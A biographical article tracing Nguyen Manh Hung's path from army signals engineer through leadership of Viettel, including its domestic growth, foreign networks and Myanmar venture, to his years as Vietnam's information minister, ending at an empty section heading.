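# Nguyen Manh Hung: From Viettel Chief Executive to Vietnam's Technology Minister

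## Training as an army engineer and first years at Viettel, 1979 to 2005

Nguyen Manh Hung (born 1962) is a Vietnamese army engineer who became general director, or chief executive, of Viettel, the country's largest telecom company. The state owns Viettel and the Ministry of National Defence runs it. Hung (Vietnamese usage goes by the given name) became minister of information and communications in 2018 and minister of science and technology in February 2025. He left government in April 2026, when the National Assembly approved Vu Hai Quan for the science post, according to the Vietnam Journal of Science and Technology's *Biography of Minister of Science and Technology Vu Hai Quan* (2026).

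### Party, army and state

The Communist Party is Vietnam's only legal party, and senior officials usually hold a Party post as well as a state one. Every five years a Party congress elects the Central Committee, from which most ministers come. The Politburo, a small group that ranks above the Central Committee, decides main policies and senior appointments. The National Assembly passes laws and formally approves the ministers whom the prime minister proposes.

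When Hung moved into government in 2018, the Party appointed him before the state did. He had been on the Central Committee since 2016. On 23 July 2018, according to Hanoi Times' *Viettel chairman appointed minister of information*, the Politburo made him secretary of the Party committee inside the Ministry of Information and Communications. The prime minister put him in charge of the ministry two days later. He was only acting minister then because the Assembly did not vote until later in the year, but the Party had settled the choice in July.

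The army answers to the Party as well as to the state, and a Party body, the Central Military Commission, heads it. Under the Government of Vietnam's *No. 05/2018/ND-CP* (2018), the decree that contains Viettel's charter, the commission manages the company, which is legally a state-owned defence enterprise attached to the defence ministry. Viettel's general director is therefore a serving officer under both the ministry and the commission. The defence ministry appointed Hung general director in 2014. According to the Ministry of Information and Communications, the prime minister made him chairman as well in June 2018.

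The army's ownership of a phone company has its origins in 1989. *Vietnam's Military Telecommunications General Corporation Renamed Military Industry and Telecoms Group* (Thayer, 2018) describes how, after Vietnam pulled its troops out of Cambodia, the defence ministry turned entire corps and divisions into corporations. These had the same legal standing as civilian firms, competed with them and formed joint ventures with foreign investors. Viettel's forerunner dates from June 1989. The businesses became an important source of army income, and the army has been slow to part with them. In January 2007 the Central Committee told the army and police to give up their commercial companies, except those directly linked to defence. The defence minister promised to hand over about 140 by 2012, including Viettel. After the global economic crisis slowed Vietnam's growth, the army shed or reorganised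 many of its small firms but kept Viettel and nine other large corporations.

Tuoi Tre News reported that the military justifies keeping some of its companies by saying they have a "dual purpose", commercial and strategic. At the time, the army had 88 companies and planned to keep 17, including Viettel. The financial and defence motives are hard to separate, and the exemption in the 2007 resolution left the army plenty of room to argue that its most profitable company was also a military necessity.

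### Soldier, student, signals officer

Hung was born on 24 July 1962. VnExpress' *The ladder climbed by Vietnam's new information ministry leader* and Quang Minh's *New Secretary of MIC Party Committee named*, a notice on the government's news site, give his birthplace as Phu Tho, a province north-west of Hanoi. VietNamNet says he was born in Tan Hong in Bac Ninh province, and none of the three explains the difference.

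The fullest record of Hung's early career is the curriculum vitae in Bảo Bình's *Portrait of new Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung*, published in the newspaper Lao Dong in February 2025. It begins in July 1979, the month he turned 17. From then until July 1986, he was first a soldier and then a student at a military signals school in Ulyanovsk, Russia. The school appears as "Information School" in the English version, which reads like a machine translation, but the Vietnamese term *thông tin* covers both information and military signals (radio and cable communications).

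From August 1986 to April 1997, Hung did technical work in the army's signals branch, rising from lieutenant through senior lieutenant and captain to major. He was a technical assistant, first at an institute (probably for signals engineering, though the English text calls it an institute of information technology) and then at Sigelco, the branch's electronics company, which grew into Viettel. Bảo Bình does not date the transfer. According to VnExpress, he was among the first officers to join when the company started in 1989, which is consistent with these dates.

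In May 1997 he moved to the business side as deputy head of the investment department at what was now the Military Electronics and Telecommunications Company. He joined the company's Party committee a year later and then became a deputy director, a post he held until March 2005. In English, his ranks for these years appear as major, lieutenant colonel and lieutenant colonel again, probably because the Vietnamese army has two grades between major and colonel, *trung tá* and *thượng tá*, and translators often use "lieutenant colonel" for either. If so, Hung had reached *thượng tá*, the higher grade, by 2005.

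VnExpress gives a somewhat different account, in which Hung graduated from Vietnam's Military Technical Academy in 1979 and won a place to study in the Soviet Union in 1980. He was 17 in 1979, so that graduation date is hard to believe. He may have entered the academy that year and left for Ulyanovsk the next, which would reconcile the two accounts. VnExpress also reports that he was head of the investment office by 1995, two years before the curriculum vitae lists him as its deputy head. The curriculum vitae is probably more reliable on that point, because it dates from his appointment to a ministry and gives months as well as years. VnExpress dates his promotion to deputy director to 2000, while the curriculum vitae gives no date for it.

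His first degree was in electrical radio engineering, according to the World Economic Forum's *Nguyen Manh Hung*. He later earned master's degrees in telecommunications from the University of Sydney and in business administration from the National Economics University in Hanoi. Quang Minh and VnExpress name the same two universities, but neither gives a year. His curriculum vitae shows no break for study after 1986, so he presumably earned both master's degrees while serving as an officer.

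### The end of the monopoly

Viettel entered the telephone business because the state decided to allow it. Until the late 1980s, a single government body, the Directorate General of Posts and Telecommunications, ran every telephone service in Vietnam. In the early 1990s, the government separated the commercial operations from the regulator and put them in a new state company, VNPT (Vietnam Posts and Telecommunications), which kept the monopoly.

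VNPT had little reason to hurry. In *Learning, Upgrading, and Innovation in the Telecommunications Industry in Vietnam*, the economist Ngo (2014) drew on 42 interviews with officials, managers, workers and industry experts, and found that it made very large profits while upgrading its network slowly. In the late 1990s, a household or business in Hanoi or Ho Chi Minh City could wait a month for a fixed line. Mobile phones were for the rich. A handset with a SIM card cost about half as much as a motorbike, plus 200 dollars in subscription fees, according to VietnamPlus' *Viettel*, a history that the state news agency published for the company's thirtieth anniversary.

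Do Trung Ta, who chaired VNPT before he became the minister responsible for telecoms, remembers the period more kindly. In VnExpress' *Former minister Do Trung Ta recalls telecom reforms that turned mobile phones* (2025), he pointed out that the network went from analogue to fully digital and that the number of telephones rose from one per 100 people in 1995 to 4.2 in 2000. Both descriptions can be true, since a monopoly that starts from almost nothing can grow fast while its service remains slow and expensive for customers.

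The market opened in stages, which is why sources date the opening differently. By Thayer's account, Prime Minister Vo Van Kiet ended the monopoly in May 1994, which allowed the defence ministry into the business. Ngo dates the formal abolition to 1995. According to Lee, in *Telecommunications in Viet Nam*, the first new fixed-line licences were also issued that year, to Viettel and to Saigon Postal and Telecom, a joint venture in which VNPT held shares. Competition in basic services was therefore between parts of the state. Before 2002 there was no clear licensing procedure. Lee describes the award of licences as largely a matter of coordination inside the government, so an applicant that belonged to the defence ministry was well placed.

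Viettel had a licence but was not yet a phone company. In the mid-1990s it formed a joint venture with an American firm, NewTel, to make telephones, fax machines and pagers. In 1998 it received permission to offer every kind of postal and telecom service, and approval as the country's fifth internet provider. Some people thought this unwise. Mai Liem Truc, then a senior official in the sector, told VietnamPlus that the firm had until then mostly done construction work. Its best technical credential was a fibre-optic cable on which it had managed to send and receive over the same line. Pham Van Tra, then defence minister, often took Truc aside after cabinet meetings and begged him to keep an eye on the company.

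### From cheap calls to a mobile network

Viettel's first real telephone business was long-distance calling over internet technology, which it launched in 2000. An ordinary long-distance call at that time held a circuit open between two cities for the whole conversation. The internet method cuts speech into small packets of data and sends them down a shared link, so many more calls fit on the same cable and each costs less to carry. Callers dialled the prefix 178 before the number. The call then travelled over the local network to Viettel's equipment, crossed the country as data and rejoined the local network at the other end.

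This suited a company with little capital, because Viettel needed only equipment in the cities it served and a link between them. It had few if any fixed-line customers of its own at first, so nearly everyone who dialled 178 used another operator's line, usually one belonging to VNPT, the incumbent. Long-distance charges dropped sharply.

Viettel also had protection from competition. Ta recalls that it received a two-year monopoly on internet calls, although VNPT had been ready to launch such a service earlier, and that the revenue gave Viettel the capital for its mobile network. This account carries some weight because Ta is a former chairman of VNPT, the company that had to stand aside. But Ta was recalling events from 25 years earlier, and the interview gives no dates for the monopoly and places Viettel's founding in the early 2000s. The scope of the monopoly is also unclear. In Lee's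 chronology, both Viettel and Saigon Postal and Telecom entered the market for international calls in 2000, so the monopoly may have applied only to calls within Vietnam.

Besides its call revenue, Viettel had the use of military resources, which Ngo found the defence ministry provided informally. She treats these as "rents", meaning income or benefits beyond what a competitive market would provide, and argues that they were productive. New operators had trouble getting land, infrastructure and finance, and competition alone would not have solved that. Military backing helped Viettel get them, while the wish to match VNPT kept its managers from simply living off the support. On this reading, the usual story of a newcomer beating a monopolist leaves out how much the ministry helped.

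Regulation also changed in Viettel's favour. In 2001 Vietnam ratified a trade agreement with the United States that required fairer regulation of telecoms, and an ordinance of May 2002 put many of the obligations into law. Lee calls this approach "asymmetric" because the tighter controls on prices and conduct applied only to operators with market power. Unlike VNPT, new entrants could run promotions to win customers. They also paid lower interconnection rates, the fees one network charges another for completing its calls. Lee puts Viettel's share of fixed lines in 2002 at 0.5 percent, while VietnamPlus dates the start of its fixed-line service to September 2003. Either way, Viettel was a very small entrant that stood to gain from all of these provisions.

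A mobile network was a much bigger undertaking than the 178 service, because an operator has to put up antennas across a wide area before a subscription is worth buying. Viettel also had to choose a technology, and it built on GSM, the European standard already in use in Vietnam. Ta favoured GSM over the American CDMA on the grounds that it was compatible with more of the world's networks and avoided a costly upgrade later. Viettel entered a market with two established networks, MobiFone and VinaPhone, both under VNPT, and a third, S-Fone, which had opened in 2003.

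Viettel launched its mobile service on 15 October 2004 with the prefix 098. Nguyen Viet Dung, later its head of business strategy, told VietnamPlus that staff drove 500 kilometres a day during ten-day campaigns to deliver SIM cards and phone cards to the provinces. The company reached a million subscribers in less than a year. Other Vietnamese networks had taken more than ten years to reach that number, according to the same history, though they had charged monopoly prices when the country was poorer.

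It is difficult to establish how much of this was Hung's doing. He was in the investment department from 1997 and, if VnExpress has the year right, became a deputy director in 2000, just as the 178 service began. He very likely worked on the plans for the mobile network, but this is a guess from his job titles. Ta does not mention Hung in his account of the period. In VietnamPlus' history, Hung first appears in 2009, on the telephone from Cambodia.

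The credit Hung has received came later and in general terms. When he took over as general director in 2014, his predecessor, Hoang Anh Xuan, called him instrumental in making Viettel strong enough to break the state monopoly, according to VietNamNet's *Viettel Group has new general director*. Four years later, Quang Minh described him as the "captain of Viettel" and linked him to its success in taking phones to the countryside. Both tributes marked a promotion, when praise is customary, and neither credits him with a particular decision before 2005. But his superiors evidently thought well of him, since in April 2005, six months after the mobile launch, he became a deputy general director of the company, by then the Military Telecommunications Corporation.

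## Leading Viettel at home and abroad, 2005 to 2018

Hung was a deputy general director of Viettel for almost nine years and its head for a little over four. Hoang Anh Xuan ran the company until early 2014, when it was already Vietnam's largest operator and had opened five of its ten foreign networks.

### From deputy to chairman

The army promoted Hung to major general in 2012. On 21 February 2014 the defence minister, General Phung Quang Thanh, presented the decision appointing him general director, and on 1 March he took over from Xuan, who had retired. Báo Nghệ An's *Appointing Major General Nguyen Manh Hung as Viettel's General Director* (2014) also dates his first promotion to deputy director, when the company was smaller, to June 2000, which supports VnExpress' date. According to the same article, Hung took over when the Vietnamese market was close to saturation, internet calls and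 messages were reducing revenue, and investing abroad had become harder. Viettel still aimed to be among the world's 20 largest telecom and IT companies.

Viettel has no conventional board. The Party committee inside the company decides strategy, large projects and personnel, according to Viettel's public disclosure for 2018, *Công bố thông tin hoạt động sản xuất kinh doanh năm 2018*. Hung was the committee's deputy secretary from 2014, so he had a strong voice in those decisions but did not formally lead the committee. After he joined the Central Committee in 2016, the Politburo also put him on the Central Military Commission, which supervised him. The commission had 23 members, according to Báo Nghệ An's *Viettel General Director appointed as member of Central Military Commission*.

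On 14 June 2018, the prime minister appointed Hung chairman of Viettel in addition to general director. He was the first chairman under the company's new charter from that January, which gives both top posts to one person, according to Viet Nam News' *Viettel’s general director appointed as new chairman* (2018). He held both posts for about six weeks. Le Dang Dung, one of his deputies, replaced him on 31 July, after Hung had moved to the information ministry.

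### Building the network first

Viettel built nearly nationwide networks before it began selling service. Phone companies usually start in the big cities, where each antenna serves many customers, and expand as money comes in. In *Viettel eyes global status in telecoms*, a 2015 VietnamPlus interview, Viettel vice president Tong Viet Trung said that the company's foreign networks covered 80 to 95 percent of the population straight after launch.

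Low prices can be profitable if enough people sign up, because most of a network's cost comes before the first call and each additional caller adds very little. Villagers often had no other network to choose, and wide coverage also attracted city people with relatives in the countryside. Trung called phone service "a normal commodity rather than a luxury". But a company has to spend heavily for a year or more before it earns anything, so it needs an owner willing to wait.

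Viettel also needed people to sell to customers who lived far from any shop. Trung described teams that sold door to door, in shops and online. By 2018 the company had staff in every district of Vietnam and a sales network that reached the communes, the smallest unit of local government. State media often credit military discipline for this effort, mostly through anecdotes such as People's Army Newspaper's account of engineers working on Peruvian peaks at minus nine degrees. VOV World reports that Viettel sent more than 10,000 staff abroad over two decades, which is firmer evidence that it could send employees where it needed them.

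The 4G launch of April 2017 is the clearest example of the method from Hung's own time in charge. The information ministry had licensed Viettel and three other operators the previous October. Bell (2017) reported in *Hanoi Rocks*, an article for the research firm TeleGeography, that Viettel installed 36,000 base stations in six months and launched with coverage for 95 percent of the population. The station count comes from Viettel. VNPT's mobile arm was aiming for 15,000 stations by the end of the year. Viettel also promised to price its 4G packages 40 to 60 percent below its 3G plans.

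According to Trung, Viettel had about 100 employees and revenue of $2 million in 2000. Six years later it was fourth in the market, with 2 million subscribers. VietnamPlus reports that Viettel overtook VNPT in revenue, subscribers and market share in 2010, but in the same history it reports that Viettel led in subscribers and profit in 2009. Thayer cites an estimate of 58.9 million customers in Vietnam in 2012. In 2013, Xuan's last full year, revenue was about 163 trillion dong ($7.7 billion) and profit was 35 trillion dong, according to VietnamPlus' *Viettel striving to expand in new markets*.

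Growth under Hung was slower and less profitable. Revenue reached 197 trillion dong in 2014 and 234 trillion in 2018, the year he left. Pre-tax profit fell from 42 trillion in 2014 to about 37 trillion in 2018, little more than Xuan's last result. The comparison is rough because Viettel may not have calculated every year on the same basis, but the figures are consistent with a company that had run out of new customers at home and was spending heavily on 4G and foreign networks. In June 2018, Hung told the prime minister that Viettel was aiming for revenue of 350 to 400 trillion dong by 2020, according to Hanoi Times' *Vietnam National Assembly appoints minister of information*. Viettel's target for 2019 was 251 trillion, so it was already far behind that goal.

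Viettel claimed more than 54 percent of mobile subscribers in 2018, while GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, put its share at over 40 percent of connections in *Mobile Economic Impact 2019 Vietnam* (2019). Viettel was the market leader by either figure, but private and foreign companies had gained almost nothing from VNPT's decline. Bell found that Viettel and the two other large state operators held 97.8 percent of all subscribers at the end of 2016, up from 94.5 percent a year before.

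### Why Viettel went abroad

Viettel began planning foreign networks in 2006, two years after its mobile launch. Dung later explained in *Viettel well set to tap AEC potentials* (Vũ) that the company had expected the Vietnamese market to fill up within about four years. Xuan told VOV World that Viettel wanted to be among the world's ten largest operators and could not get there from Vietnam alone.

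Mai Liem Truc, the former telecoms official, remembers telephoning Hung in Cambodia in 2009, when Viettel had just become first in Vietnam. Hung answered that this was nothing by world standards, that he did not like being number one, and that the company would have to put pressure on itself to keep rising. In VietNamNet's *Telecom Viettel expands overseas ventures*, he argued that "voluntarily venturing into difficult circumstances" would force Viettel to think and work in new ways. Dung gave a commercial reason for entering poor countries, saying that Viettel had a better chance there against groups such as Vodafone and France Telecom, which hesitated to invest in them.

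Hung also liked large targets, and the press did not always report them accurately. VDSC's *Viettel expects big overseas business* (2012) quotes him forecasting 190 million subscribers outside Vietnam by the end of 2012. Viettel had 43 million five years later. He was probably referring to the population of its markets, since the five countries where it then operated had about 85 million people and it planned to enter others with 100 million more.

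### Cambodia, from licence to market leader

Viettel obtained an investment licence in Cambodia in 2006, according to *Metfone's major fibre expansion* (Brennan and Weinland, 2011). *Viettel expands its operation in Cambodia* (VGP, 2009), from the Vietnamese government's news site, gives the date as June 2007, perhaps for a later permit. Viettel was the eighth operator to receive a licence in a country of fewer than 15 million people. When its network, Metfone, officially opened on 19 February 2009, it already had more than 1,000 base stations, 5,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and 500,000 users from a three-month trial.

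Local brand names were part of Viettel's plan for foreign markets. "Viettel does not use the Viettel brand but adopts a local branding," Hung told VOV World, citing Cambodia as an example. He contrasted this with the usual practice of taking a brand abroad, but did not give a reason in that remark. His colleagues came closer to explaining it. Trung spoke of respect for "local people's pride", and Dung said that Viettel chose names to suit each country's culture and wishes. None of them mentioned that a local name also made the Vietnamese army's ownership less conspicuous.

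Metfone gave away SIM cards at first. It stopped in May 2009 because the offer was ineffective and wasted phone numbers, its managing director, Nguyen Duy Tho, told Green in *Bringing telecoms from across the border*. Metfone kept building its network, and eight months after the launch it had 2,000 active base stations and planned 3,000 more within weeks. By 2011 it claimed 16,000 of the country's roughly 20,000 kilometres of fibre. The Cambodian telecoms minister thought the claimed share was about right, while the head of a rival fibre company put Metfone's total at 10,000 to 15,000 kilometres. Another competitor warned that a network reaching every commune would take an "extremely long" time to pay for itself.

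Customers benefited from a price war that Metfone had helped to intensify. Bangkok Post's *The great mobile shake out* reported that calls cost one US cent a minute, compared with five or six in Thailand, and that operators were losing millions of dollars a year. Mfone became insolvent and another operator sold its business, reducing the number of operators from eight to six within a month.

Metfone survived, but its size is uncertain. In 2011 it claimed 8 million subscribers, though the rival fibre executive thought 4.7 million more likely. Tìm hiểu Việt Nam, reporting on Viettel Global's tenth anniversary in December 2016, put the number at 5.5 million, so the earlier claim probably included many unused SIM cards. The same article gives Metfone 37 percent of the market. *Metfone owns 48-percent share of Cambodia’s telecom market* (2019), from Vietnam's Ministry of Information and Communications,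 says its share reached 48 percent after two years and stayed there. Both sources describe Metfone as the market leader.

The ministry reported that Viettel recovered its investment in four years and had received 250 million dollars in dividends by the end of 2018, nearly six times its initial capital. That multiple overstates the return because it is based on starting capital of little more than 40 million dollars. Tho said in 2009 that Metfone had spent 80 million on its broadband network alone, so loans or Metfone's own earnings must have paid for much of the construction.

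Rivals complained that the Cambodian government favoured Metfone because of its military owner, for example by letting it put up masts in parts of Phnom Penh where they could not. When Green raised this, Tho asked for an example and said that Metfone had the same difficulties as everyone else but was willing to pay high rents. Internet providers complained that they had to compete with Metfone's retail prices while buying capacity from it, as it was then the only wholesaler. Tho replied that they could match those prices and still make a profit, and that broadband had become 40 percent cheaper when Metfone arrived. He did not deny that Metfone sold to retail customers in Phnom Penh as well as in the countryside.

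### The foreign record in 2017 and 2018

Viettel repeated the method in nine more countries. The launch dates below come from the company's 2018 disclosure, and the results come from Vietnam Investment Review (2018).

| Country | Local brand | Launch | Result reported in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Metfone | February 2009 | Profit; investment recovered |
| Laos | Unitel | October 2009 | Profit; investment recovered |
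| Haiti | Natcom | September 2011 | Profit |
| Mozambique | Movitel | May 2012 | Profit |
| Timor-Leste | Telemor | March 2013 | Profit; investment recovered |
| Cameroon | Nexttel | September 2014 | Profit |
| Peru | Bitel | October 2014 | Profit |
| Burundi | Lumitel | March 2015 | Profit |
| Tanzania | Halotel | October 2015 | Loss |
| Myanmar | Mytel | June 2018 | Loss |

Viettel had about 43 million customers abroad at the end of 2017, 15 percent more than a year earlier, according to Hanoi Times' *Viettel Global has new CEO*. Vietnam Investment Review's *Viettel is the only domestic corporation to pass the $1-billion revenue* put the company's overseas revenue for the year at $1.7 billion and ranked it first in five of its ten markets.

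The best check on these claims is the accounts of Viettel Global, the subsidiary that holds most of the foreign networks, though they cover fewer markets than the company's publicity does. They exclude Peru, the most profitable market, which appears in the parent's books, and revenue from Laos, because Viettel Global owns less than half of Unitel, the operator there. Viettel Global therefore reported revenue of only about 19 trillion dong, or some 840 million dollars, in 2017.

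Viettel Global's profit after tax had already fallen from 2.3 trillion dong in 2014 to 500 billion in 2015, according to VnExpress' *Exchange, interest rates take bite out of Viettel's global operations*. It then lost 3.42 trillion in 2016 and 481 billion in 2017. People's Army Newspaper's *Viettel Global achieves high turnover* (2018) reported a pre-tax profit of 27 billion for 2017 but not the after-tax loss. Both figures can be correct, because a company owes tax on its profits in one country, such as Cambodia, even if it loses money in another, such as Tanzania. People's Army Newspaper's *Although its net revenue's down, Viettel Global's share value's up* reported a pre-tax loss of about 139 billion dong for 2018. Bizhub's *Viettel Global posts highest profit in four years in 2018* reported only a record gross profit, which does not deduct overheads and interest.

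A much harsher government report to the National Assembly put the 2018 losses of Viettel's unprofitable foreign projects at 349 million dollars, out of 367 million for all state companies, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnamese SOEs outward investment projects take big losses*. This is consistent with the accounts, because the government counted only the projects that lost money, while Viettel Global offsets losses in one country with profits in another.

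Viettel mainly defended the losses as planned. Dung told Vietnam Investment Review that a foreign network usually became profitable after three years, and that Tanzania and Myanmar were larger and newer than the rest. This was a reasonable argument for Myanmar, where the network had been open for only four months, but the Tanzanian network had already had its three years. Viettel also blamed exchange rates. It invested in dollars but its customers paid in local money, so its debts grew in local terms when those currencies fell. Exchange-rate losses came to 3.01 trillion dong in 2016, nearly as much as the whole deficit, but currency risk is part of investing in poor countries.

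Viettel Global's auditor, Deloitte, also had reservations. KIS Vietnam's *Phát hành riêng lẻ là lựa chọn duy nhất*, a note on the 2017 accounts, describes assets in Haiti that Viettel Global still carried at a 2008 valuation, although the 2010 earthquake had reportedly damaged them. The company's short-term debts exceeded its short-term assets by 3.29 trillion dong. It looked for a strategic investor and found none, so its parent bought 800 million new shares for 8 trillion dong, in effect using profits from Vietnamese customers to pay for the foreign expansion.

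After succeeding Hung, Dung planned to stop expanding in Africa because Viettel had struggled to make money there, according to Hanoi Times. Gross profit across the business as a whole rose from 16 percent of revenue in 2016 to 37.7 percent in 2020, according to Viettel Global's *Báo cáo thường niên 2020*, and People's Army Newspaper put revenue in 2025 at more than 44 trillion dong. Hung's networks were worth more than their 2018 results suggested, though his successors had to make them profitable.

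### Mytel and the Myanmar army

Viettel's venture in Myanmar drew criticism of a different kind, over its ties to the military. Viettel owns 49 percent of the operator, Mytel. Star High, a subsidiary of the army-owned Myanmar Economic Corporation, owns 28 percent, and a consortium of 11 local companies owns the other 23 percent. About 50 senior officers attended the launch on 9 June 2018, according to Sann Oo in *Military-linked telecoms operator Mytel launches network*. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, was among them. He seized power in a coup in 2021. Mytel also used equipment belonging to a military-run operator.

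The fullest criticism came in December 2020 from Justice For Myanmar, a campaign group that wants foreign companies to cut ties with the Myanmar army. *Nodes of Corruption, Lines of Abuse* (2020) argued that Mytel gave the army income outside the state budget and access to foreign technology. It also alleged that Viettel's staff maintained secret military infrastructure and worked inside bases closed to the civilian government. The group drew partly on internal files that a Viettel subsidiary had put online by mistake, so its account of the business links has some documentary support. The group also claimed that Viettel was supporting war crimes through these activities, a legal argument that no court had tested at the time.

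Neither Mytel nor Viettel answered Radio Free Asia's questions about the findings. In Mytel's defence, The Diplomat (2020) pointed out that, unlike other army-linked businesses, it began under Aung San Suu Kyi's civilian government, which issued its licence in January 2017. The licence made it lawful for Mytel to operate but did not change the army's share of the profits. Radio Free Asia's *In Myanmar, Vietnamese firms learn the political risks of backing the junta*, a later commentary, called Mytel "a military-to-military investment". Hung had left Viettel by the time the criticism appeared, but the company obtained the licence, built the network and opened it while he was general director.

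### From phone calls to missiles

Hung wanted Viettel to make the equipment it used. At the anniversary event in December 2016, he announced that the group would research and produce high technology as well as sell phone services. Viettel had already started this work. Thayer reports that it broke with the Chinese supplier Huawei in late 2012 and began making its own phones. It then produced radios for the Vietnamese army in 2013 and announced military drones in 2014, according to the same account. In 2017 the prime minister recognised Viettel as a defence and security enterprise, and "Industry" was added to its name in January 2018.

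According to VietnamPlus, Viettel had developed billing and messaging systems, 4G base stations, radars and an airspace management system by 2019. Its revenue from research and manufacturing totaled 17.4 trillion dong over 2017 and 2018, with a profit of 5.25 trillion. The main buyers were presumably Viettel's own networks and the armed forces, so these figures are weak evidence that its products could compete in an open market. VietnamPlus also ranked Viettel among the world's five largest makers of telecom equipment, but its revenue from research and manufacturing was too small for that to be credible.

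The account of Viettel's military work has better support from outside sources. *Viettel acts as dominant force in Vietnam’s military modernisation*, from the defence trade publisher Shephard Media, describes Viettel as the country's largest defence company. Its products now include a coastal missile system with a range of 80 kilometres, which entered naval service in April 2024, almost six years after Hung left.

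### How much of it was Hung's doing

Viettel overtook VNPT under Xuan, and VietNamNet reported at the handover in 2014 that the company had already invested in nine countries. Hung therefore inherited and completed the four networks that opened in Cameroon, Peru, Burundi and Tanzania over the next two years. Of Viettel's ten foreign markets, only Myanmar was a new commitment in his time. Hanoi Times reported in 2018 that Hung was highly regarded as the "architect" of Viettel's success, which is too generous if it means him alone.

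He was an unusually prominent deputy, however. He was in Cambodia the year Metfone opened, and he explained the foreign strategy to the press while Xuan was still in charge. Dung also has a claim to credit for the strategy. Bizhub's *Viettel targets European expansion* names him as the deputy responsible for international investment and says he travelled to more than 100 countries looking for opportunities. Without minutes of the Party committee's meetings, nobody outside Viettel can tell which of the three men first proposed a given market, or who argued against it.

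## Minister of Information and Communications, 2018 to 2025

Hung left Viettel for the ministry that regulated it. The ministry licensed phone companies, assigned radio frequencies, and oversaw the press, publishing, broadcasting and the internet. In July 2018 it still directly controlled MobiFone, one of Viettel's two main competitors, and its minister had just lost his post in a scandal over a MobiFone purchase.

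### The MobiFone scandal and Hung's appointment

In late 2015 MobiFone bought 95 percent of AVG (Audio Visual Global), a private pay-TV company, for nearly 8.9 trillion dong (about $390 million). Duy Khang reported in *Viettel chairman takes Party post at Vietnam’s information ministry after minister suspension* (2018) that AVG had total assets of only 206 billion dong and accumulated losses of 1.6 trillion. Truong Minh Tuan, then a deputy minister, signed the ministry's approval of the purchase that December and became minister the following April.

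The Party's Politburo disciplined Tuan on 16 July 2018, according to DTiNews' *Minister of Information-Communication Truong Minh Tuan suspended* (2018). Prime Minister Nguyen Xuan Phuc gave him a formal warning on 18 July, and President Tran Dai Quang suspended him on 23 July. Hung replaced him as the ministry's Party secretary the same day. Most reports say the Politburo chose Hung, though Quang Minh names the Secretariat, which handles the Party's daily business. Phuc made Hung acting minister on 25 July through Decision 900.

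The National Assembly approved Hung's appointment in October 2018. Some accounts say September, but the Assembly was not due to meet until October, as Viet Tuan (2018) noted at the time in *Viettel CEO appointed information ministry leader*. Deputies removed Hung's predecessor, Tuan, on 23 October and voted on Hung by secret ballot the next day. He received 461 votes from the 469 deputies present (Ngoc Thanh, *Major General Nguyen Manh Hung officially holds the position of Minister*), or 98.3 percent. The approval rate of 95.05 percent in *Minister of Information and Communications officially named* (Vietnam's Ministry of Information and Communications, 2018) must be a share of the Assembly's full membership, which would make it 485.

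In December 2019, a Hanoi court sentenced Tuan to 14 years in prison and Tuan's predecessor, Nguyen Bac Son, to life over the AVG purchase. Son had taken 3 million dollars in bribes to push the deal through and Tuan 200,000, according to VCCI (2019), Vietnam's chamber of commerce. By the sentencing, AVG's chairman had repaid MobiFone nearly 8.8 trillion dong.

According to the Ministry of Information and Communications, the Politburo also gave Hung a second Party post, as a deputy head of the Central Committee's Communication and Education Commission, which directs propaganda. He therefore helped lead both the Party body that guided the press and the ministry that regulated it.

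### "Make in Vietnam"

Hung's first big campaign as minister, which began in 2019, urged Vietnamese companies to design their own technology. The ministry used the slogan "Make in Vietnam" because "made in Vietnam" already covers phones that a foreign company designs and only assembles there, and it wanted local firms to do the designing too. In January 2020 the prime minister issued a supporting directive asking firms to "gradually master technology, actively design and manufacture", according to DTiNews. He also called for 100,000 digital technology firms by 2030, twice the number at the time, as Hanoi Times reported.

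Hung had pursued the same idea at Viettel when the company began to build its own network equipment. In an article for VietNamNet, he argued that each industrial revolution allows only five or six countries to become developed, and that Vietnam would struggle to join them without its own products and platforms. VietNamNet reported that a deputy recalled in 2024 that Hung had also told the Assembly Vietnam would lack bargaining power with Google and Facebook without domestic social networks. The government would hesitate to cut off services that Vietnamese users could not replace.

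The number of firms is a poor measure of success because a company can count as a digital business while doing only contract work for foreign clients. According to VietNamNet, a later government programme kept the target of 100,000 firms but added that at least five should reach the level of those in advanced countries. The added target is closer to what Hung wanted, but it is harder to measure.

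Hung's forecast for domestic social networks was too optimistic. In Hanoi Times' *Vietnam social networks have content filter*, he predicted that they would have as many users as foreign ones by 2020 or 2021. According to Quang Minh, he put the domestic total at 65 million, against 58 million for Facebook. But the domestic figure covers all Vietnamese platforms combined, so it probably counts many people more than once. In late 2020, Hanoi Times still called Facebook the unchallenged leader.

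### The digital transformation programme

In June 2020 the prime minister approved a much broader plan at the request of Hung's ministry. *Introducing Program for National Digital Transformation by 2025 with Orientations Towards 2030* (Prime Minister of Vietnam, 2020) set targets for government, business and daily life. By 2025 ministries and provinces were to process 90 percent of their files electronically, more than half the population was to have a digital payment account, and the digital economy was to make up 20 percent of GDP. Vietnam was also to reach the top 70 in the United Nations' ranking of online government.

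The information ministry had no direct authority over other ministries or the provinces, so it relied on plans and rankings. Each ministry and province had to write its own digital plan. The information ministry then scored them every year on matters such as infrastructure, data use and cybersecurity, and published the results. According to *Responsive Centralism* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025), the Party also used the scores in its reviews of officials, so a poor result could hurt a provincial leader's chances of promotion.

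By 2024 Vietnam was close to both headline targets. The digital economy accounted for 18.3 percent of GDP, and the country had risen from 86th to 71st in the UN ranking, one place short of the goal. Nguyen and Nguyen date the rise to 2020–2024 in one passage and to 2022–2024 in another. Both can be right if Vietnam made no progress in the ranking during the programme's first two years. Nguyen and Nguyen also give the top 50 as the target for 2025, but the prime minister's decision sets that target for 2030.

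Their article is favourable to the programme and was funded by the science ministry, which Hung was leading when it appeared. Even so, it gives several reasons not to credit him with all the growth. Online shopping, ride-hailing and payment apps were already expanding with little state help. The pandemic then forced offices and schools online, and Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh said it had done more for digital transformation than the previous decade. The Ministry of Public Security controls key national databases, and Nguyen and Nguyen consider it arguably the most powerful body in the field.

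More than 4,500 administrative procedures are now available online, from registering a birth to renewing a business licence. But most provincial websites for these services do not meet the standards for protecting personal data, according to the same article. Officials competing in a ranking have more reason to put services online quickly than to make them secure, unless the ranking gives security enough weight.

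### Fewer newspapers

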